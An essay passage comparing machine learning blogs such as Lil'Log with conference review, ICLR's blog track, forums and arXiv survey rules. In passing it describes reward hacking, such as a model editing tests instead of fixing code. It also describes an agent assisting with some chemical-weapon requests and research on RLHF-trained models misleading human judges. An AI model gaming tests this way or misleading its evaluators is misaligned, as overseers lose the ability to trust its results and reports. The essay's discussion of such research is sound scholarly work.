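Weng describes most papers in a paragraph or two, often with a figure from the paper, and sometimes adds a judgement. ChemCrow, for instance, gives a language model 13 tools for chemistry. A language model graded its answers about equal to plain GPT-4's, but human experts thought ChemCrow's were far better. Weng took this as a warning about using models to grade work in fields where they lack expertise. She ends the post with limitations she noticed across the papers, including agents' difficulty changing a plan after an unexpected error.

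Lil'Log's *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers an older and more scattered literature. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying to earn a numerical reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward without doing the intended task, as when a model that should fix a program edits the tests instead. Weng starts with definitions and simple game-like environments, moves on to language models that learn from human ratings, and ends by briefly covering remedies.

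She also connects the topic to a familiar problem in classification. If every photograph of a wolf in the training data has snow in it, a classifier may learn to detect snow. In both cases, the system finds a shortcut to a good score. The comparison helps readers who know one literature understand the other, which a paper about a single method would have little reason to do. Weng also found that most of the work was theoretical and that practical remedies were scarce, especially for language models.

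### Who uses the surveys

Weng ends her posts with a ready-made citation that names her own website as the journal, and researchers do cite them. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) cites her agents post in its introduction as one of several references for what a language agent is, not as evidence that any particular method works. That seems about the right way to use a survey, since a claim about a method should rest on the paper that tested it.

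The post is also familiar to programmers. LangChain, which makes software for building applications on language models, uses it as the sample page in its instructions for loading text from the web. This suggests that the company expected its users to recognise the post, or at least that someone there knew of it, but not that anyone checked the content.

### Keeping a survey current

A survey goes out of date faster than an explanation of one mechanism, so Weng updates hers. She marks small additions with a dated note, such as one from January 2023 about a new section in a post on running large models efficiently. That month she also published *The Transformer Family Version 2.0*, in which she reorganised a post from 2020 and added newer papers, making it about twice as long. The title marks it as a revision, and she explains at the top what she changed.

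For other topics, she writes a new post and leaves the old one unchanged. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) returns to agents, the subject of her June 2023 post. A harness is the software around a model that decides how it plans, uses tools, stores information and checks its results. Weng now adds workflow design, permission controls and other components to her earlier list of planning, memory and tools. Someone who finds the 2023 post through a search engine will get a clear account of the field at that time, but may not realise that Weng's own thinking has since developed.

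Informal review at Lil'Log varies from post to post. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, gave Weng "super valuable feedback and direct edits" on *Why We Think* (2025). That post surveys ways to let models spend longer on a problem before they answer, many of which depend on reinforcement learning. Schulman was well qualified to review it, but by then he was also Weng's colleague at another company, Thinking Machines Lab.

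Weng thanks ChatGPT for helping her draft the memory section of the agents post and says that she learned a lot from the conversation. The section lists five methods for searching a large store of information quickly, and it describes one of them, FAISS, incorrectly. Weng writes that FAISS assumes the distances between items follow a bell curve, and therefore that the items form clusters. But FAISS is a software library that includes versions of two other methods on her list, and it does not need that assumption to sort items into clusters. The reasoning is also faulty, because distances can follow a bell curve when there are no clusters. Readers can't tell from the post whether the mistake came from ChatGPT or from Weng, but they can tell from her acknowledgement which section to double-check.

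### An insider's view

Weng joined OpenAI about a year after she started the blog. She worked on a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube, and from 2021 she led the company's applied research team, which built tests and filters for hateful or violent output. She left in November 2024, about two weeks before she published her survey of reward hacking, and later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. For most of the time she has written the blog, she has worked for companies with a stake in the research she surveys.

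Readers benefit from this because a survey depends on its author's sense of what matters. When Weng wrote that reward hacking was probably one of the main obstacles to using more autonomous AI systems, she had spent years working on the safety of deployed models. An outsider could have read the same papers and still not known which problems were obstacles in practice. Her jobs also gave her access to reviewers like Schulman.

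The drawback is that readers can't see the basis for some of her judgements. She may know from unpublished work that a method fails but be unable to say so. If she leaves the method out, readers can't tell whether she did so deliberately or overlooked it. Her employer's products also appear in the surveys. In the agents post, she calls ChatGPT plugins and a related OpenAI feature good examples of tool use "working in practice" without mentioning that she worked for OpenAI. Four months later, in a survey of attacks on language models, she was more open and mentioned her team's work on making the models safe.

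There is little sign that Weng wrote to promote her employers. In her post on agents, she reports that experts preferred ChemCrow to plain GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. She also describes a test in which an agent went along with four of 11 requests to make known chemical weapons. Readers can check both results through her references.

Weng's 2026 post on harnesses shows how hard it is to judge an insider's interests from outside. She predicts that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, will come in the near term through better harnesses rather than models that rewrite their own weights, and she labels this as her own prediction. The newsletter Latent Space, in *Lilian Weng summarizes 35 papers on Harness Engineering for RSI* (2026), welcomed the post and read it as a hint about Thinking Machines' plans. Just over three weeks later, Weng left the company, and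 OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was returning to work on recursive self-improvement, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*.

The prediction may still be right, and Weng includes evidence that complicates it. She describes an experiment in which a program that repeatedly improved its own improvement method got better with GPT-4 but worse with two weaker models. She also worries about systems that can edit the software they run on, and argues that permissions and security should stay outside their control. But a reader in early July could not have known that she would soon be working on the subject for OpenAI. Naming her employer at the top of each post would help, but it would not have revealed her upcoming job.

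## How blogs compare with journals, conference blog tracks and forums

Alammar and Weng could publish posts without anyone's approval or review. The table compares personal blogs with large conferences, conference blog tracks and forums, where readers vote and comment. Journals resemble conferences in this comparison, though they usually have no fixed deadline.

| | Personal blog | Conference paper | Conference blog track | Forum post |
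|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop publication | Only the author | Organisers, advised by reviewers | Organisers, advised by reviewers | Moderators |
| Who checks the content | People the author asks, then any reader | Experts the conference assigns | Reviewers the track assigns | Readers who choose to comment |
| How corrections appear | The author edits the page, with or without a note | Usually in a new version or a later paper | As changes in a public GitHub copy | As edits, or in comments below the post |
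| Whether the text lasts | As long as someone maintains the site | In the conference's archive | On the conference's site and GitHub | As long as the forum runs |
| What credit the author gets | Readers, and some citations | A formal publication | A conference acceptance and a poster | Votes, and some citations |

### What conference review provides

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, reported 19,525 valid submissions in its retrospective on the 2026 review process. Authors withdrew about 5,000 and the organisers rejected 779 for breaking rules. The organisers decided on 13,763 papers with the help of 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, or about four reviews per reviewer. They accepted 5,355 papers. ICLR gives its acceptance rate as 27.4% of all valid submissions, which is equivalent to 39% of the papers that reached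 a decision.

Authors who submit to ICLR get criticism from several reviewers they did not choose, which few bloggers can arrange. But the review system is under strain, with submissions rising by 68% in a year while the number of reviewers rose by 18%, according to ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026). The conference increased its number of area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews, from 823 to 1,634.

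Language models gave conference organisers more to check. ICLR ran two detectors on every review and alerted area chairs when both classed a review as entirely machine-written. It did not reject such reviews automatically, because detectors make mistakes and a reviewer might use a model only to polish the wording. ICLR also searched submissions for references to papers that do not exist. The software raised many false alarms, for instance when an author had translated a foreign title into English, so ICLR rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had checked it. On a personal blog, an invented reference goes unnoticed until a reader tries to look it up.

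Partway through the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that handles the reviews, and released the names of many authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR reset all scores to what they were before authors replied to reviewers, and asked new area chairs to infer how each discussion would have ended. Personal blogs avoid this problem because they have no acceptance decision to manipulate.

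ICLR later found that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptances looked similar to previous years, and took this as a sign that the repair had worked. This is weak evidence, because decisions could be just as unreliable as before and still show the same pattern. The organisers of ICLR's blog track call conference reviewing "noisy", citing a 2020 analysis by Tran and colleagues. A direct test would give the same papers to two separate groups of reviewers and count how often they disagreed, but the retrospective reports no such test.

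### Fewer places for a survey

Before 2025, an author whose survey was rejected by a conference could still post it on arXiv. That year, arXiv began requiring computer science surveys to pass peer review first. 404 Media quoted arXiv as complaining of submissions that were "little more than annotated bibliographies". Weng's surveys offer much more than that, but an equally good survey by an unknown author would now have to pass peer review too. The rule means moderators don't have to separate good surveys from annotated bibliographies themselves.

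The cap of two submissions a month is less of a problem for a survey writer, who is unlikely to finish three in that time. Avasthi points out that rejected submissions also count towards the cap. But it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. arXiv has a practical reason for the cap, since Boboris reports that September 2026's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five papers.

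Authors can update a survey after posting it on arXiv. The site has a separate limit for replacements, which allows one a week once a paper has reached its fifth version. That is far more often than Weng revises a post.

The Stanford Digital Repository responded to the 2025 rule by inviting Stanford authors to deposit their surveys there and immediately receive a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes a document easier to find and cite. Only people at Stanford can use this option, and few readers look for new machine learning papers in a university repository.

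Conferences are also setting limits. For 2027, ICLR allows each author at most 20 papers and each "new author" only one. This gives newcomers fewer chances at a conference just as arXiv has begun requiring surveys to be approved by a conference or journal. Newcomers can post on a personal blog without either restriction, but their blogs have few readers.

### ICLR's blog track

ICLR opened its blog track in 2022, the year after Distill stopped. In *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions*, Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues complained, as Distill's editors had, that blog posts help the field but earn their authors little credit. They thought this was why most successful blogs belonged to large companies or to established researchers such as Weng. They also noted that a blog needs many posts to gain a following, whereas the track would let someone publish just one.

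Bubeck and colleagues thought that Distill had stayed small partly because it had no link to a major conference, and partly because its interactive graphics daunted most authors. ICLR's blog track rejects Distill's standard of "100+ hours" per article and asks for clear writing instead. It originally accepted only Markdown, a simple text format that can include images and equations. Distill still influenced the track, whose author template uses a page layout called "distill".

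At first, the ICLR blog track let authors write only about papers that ICLR had already published, and not about their own work or anything from their own institution. Authors may now cover almost any topic in machine learning, and they declare conflicts of interest instead of avoiding them. Reviewers then judge whether the post is critical and objective enough. The original rule would have barred Weng from writing about OpenAI's papers while she worked there, but the current rules would allow it if she declared the connection. Posts still may not advertise earlier publications by their authors or their authors' laboratories.

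ICLR's blog track uses double-blind review, so authors and reviewers are not told each other's names. According to ICLR's *Call For Blogposts*, reviewers consider how clearly a post explains its subject, as well as any new insights or repeated experiments. This gives clear explanation a formal value that it lacks at most conferences. The anonymity is imperfect because authors submit through a public GitHub page whose history may reveal who they are. ICLR asks reviewers not to check that history, and argues that the arrangement is no worse than reviewing a paper already posted on arXiv by its authors. The comparison is fair, though both arrangements depend on reviewers' good faith.

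ICLR's blog track has grown but is still small compared with the conference. It accepted 20 of more than 60 submissions in its first year and 22 posts in 2024, as ICLR reported that year. In 2025 it accepted 48 of 96, according to ICLR's *Announcing Accepted Blogposts*. The 2026 conference had 58 blog posters and more than 5,300 accepted papers.

The posts that ICLR (2026) accepted vary a lot. Clara Meister's post is close in spirit to Olah's and Alammar's work. She derives UnigramLM, a method for splitting text into tokens, because she could not find a clear derivation. Another post introduces the main tools of mechanistic interpretability. Andy Arditi re-examines a paper about how language models represent graphs, and argues that induction heads explain the result more simply. Some posts present new methods and resemble ordinary research papers. Some are still long even though the 100-hour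 standard was dropped, with estimated reading times ranging from 12 to 84 minutes.

For survey writers, the main drawback of a conference blog track is its fixed schedule. The deadline for the 2026 track was 7 December 2025, and decisions came on 21 February. An author who finished a survey in June would have waited about eight months for an answer. Work on agents moved so fast in 2023 that Weng's survey would have lost much of its value during a delay that long.

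### When readers check the work

One post in the 2026 track re-examines *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a peer-reviewed paper that ICLR published the year before. The paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to earn high ratings, usually from a second "reward model" that imitates human judges. It reported that this training made models better at convincing people but no more accurate, and presented this as an unintended result of normal practice.

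In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute a paper they had set out to build on. One of that paper's tasks was to choose between two answers, A and B, to a question about a long story. When they reran the code, each trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time. They found that the code cut every story to 482 tokens, less than an eighth of what the model could read, so the model usually lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was given none of the story and could score only how convincing an argument sounded.

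Chandna and colleagues then supplied the missing text, switched to a model that could process longer passages, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose along with the reward, whereas it had fallen slightly in the original setup.

Their critique also has weaknesses. When they put the shortened stories back into the new setup, accuracy dropped, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although they attribute the effect entirely to it in their summary. They also tested only one of the paper's settings and did not repeat its experiments with human judges. Still, they showed that the original setup was much less normal than readers had assumed.

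They posted the critique on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025, before it appeared in the blog track. The post includes a reply from the paper's authors, who argued that many companies also shorten texts in training, and that real people often judge answers without reading a long source. One reader compared the two and found the reply unconvincing. The reader also pointed out a probable labelling mistake in the critique and had Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 search the original code for more bugs. The search found a few possible ones, which the reader had not verified.

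This checking was more thorough than a conference can normally expect. Each new training run needed eight powerful processors for about three days, which a reviewer with four papers to assess is unlikely to attempt. But the checking was slow and depended on luck. Chandna and colleagues first contacted one of the paper's authors about a year before publishing, and they found the problem only because they wanted to reuse the code.

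Comments like these can amount to review, and anyone can read them next to the post, but nobody has to write them. A conference assigns reviewers to obscure papers as well as famous ones, while a forum post that interests nobody may get no scrutiny. Votes do not replace review, because people may vote for a post without checking it. The reader who did examine the critique gave it a "strong upvote" partly for its authors' diligence and partly because the reply was interesting to read.

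### The logit lens

Forum posts can also introduce methods that researchers use for years. In 2020 a pseudonymous LessWrong user, nostalgebraist, proposed the logit lens, a way to see which word a language model ranks highest partway through its calculations. A transformer passes each word's vector through many layers, and a final step turns the last layer's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to the vectors from earlier layers. For the text "The capital of France is", the early layers might give no sensible answer, while "Paris" might score highest from some middle layer onwards.

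Saphra and Wiegreffe say the method is widely used in mechanistic interpretability and cite the forum post alongside later papers that developed the idea. The post's author therefore received academic credit under a pseudonym, without getting the work accepted at a conference.

In 2024, critics including Wiegreffe argued that the logit lens gives a largely incomplete causal explanation. If "Paris" is the top prediction at layer 20, the final step could read the answer there, but the later layers might not be using it. If layer 10 produces nonsense, the model may already have the answer in a form that later layers convert. To find out, a researcher has to change the vector at that layer and see whether the output changes.

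Researchers in natural language processing had already raised similar problems with probing, so a reviewer from that field might have asked for such a test in 2020. A reviewer might also have rejected the post as too exploratory, and researchers would then have waited longer for a useful tool that needs little compute. Because the idea was so easy to try, publishing early was probably worth the risk, as long as readers treated the results as clues rather than proof.

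### Text that changes or disappears

A personal blogger can change a post at any time, so a citation may lead to text that the person citing it never saw. If Alammar quietly restored the missing "may" to his claim about long sentences, anyone who had quoted the old version would seem to have misquoted him. A dated note reduces the problem but does not preserve the earlier text. A post can also disappear entirely if the blogger stops paying for the website.

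GitHub is a partial solution because it records every change to a file. ICLR keeps a public copy of its blog track there. Many personal blogs use GitHub too, but the record helps only if the author makes it public and readers know where to look.

In *Requirements for a cooperative information infrastructure*, Ochsner and Pampel (2026) propose a more systematic way to identify and preserve blog posts. They examined 866 German scholarly blogs, few of which had permanent identifiers, interviewed 13 bloggers and invited public comments on a draft of their recommendations. They recommend that every post have a DOI and that bloggers mark any substantial change as a new version with a link to the previous one. Repositories would store copies of the text, images, links and comments in several places. A single archive is not enough because it can go offline, as the repository of the EU-funded BlogForever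 project did.

Rogue Scholar, an archive that opened in 2023, stores the full text of participating blogs and can automatically register a DOI for each new post. It held 171 blogs in October 2025. Bloggers must choose a licence that lets anyone reuse their writing with credit, which may put off someone who hopes to turn posts into a book, as Alammar did.

The bloggers interviewed disagreed about how much to keep. Most wanted to control what an archive preserves, while some asked for safeguards against later changes. These wishes conflict when a post contains an embarrassing mistake, because its author may not want to preserve the version that readers most need to see.

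The sample is mainly humanities and social science blogs, and the recommendations do not fully fit machine learning. They do not mention interactive diagrams. An archive built to these requirements could keep Alammar's drawings, but it might lose a Distill-style figure that runs a small model in the reader's browser.

### Whether researchers trust blog posts

Rainer and Williams (2020), in *Practitioner-generated blog posts as evidence for software engineering research*, analysed a 2018 survey in which 44 researchers rated how credible blog posts by working programmers are in general. On a scale where 0 meant that no post is credible and 4 or 5 counted as high, the median answer was 3 and the mean 2.7. Rainer and Williams warn that respondents may have chosen 3 because it was the safest answer, since posts vary so much.

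The researchers also disagreed about what makes a post credible. Sound reasoning was rated extremely important by 40%, more than for any other criterion, compared with 32% for reporting data. Those who trusted blogs most were especially likely to value reasoning. One sceptic wrote that if researchers began to trust blogs, "we might as well stop doing scientific research". Rainer and Williams noticed that some respondents made confident claims in their own answers without evidence or citations, much as bloggers do.

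These results apply only partly to machine learning explainers. The survey was small, is now eight years old, and concerned posts in which programmers describe their own experience, which readers usually cannot verify. A reader who doubts Alammar's account of self-attention can redo the arithmetic or read the original paper. The results apply better to Weng's judgements about which problems matter in practice, because readers cannot check those in the same way.
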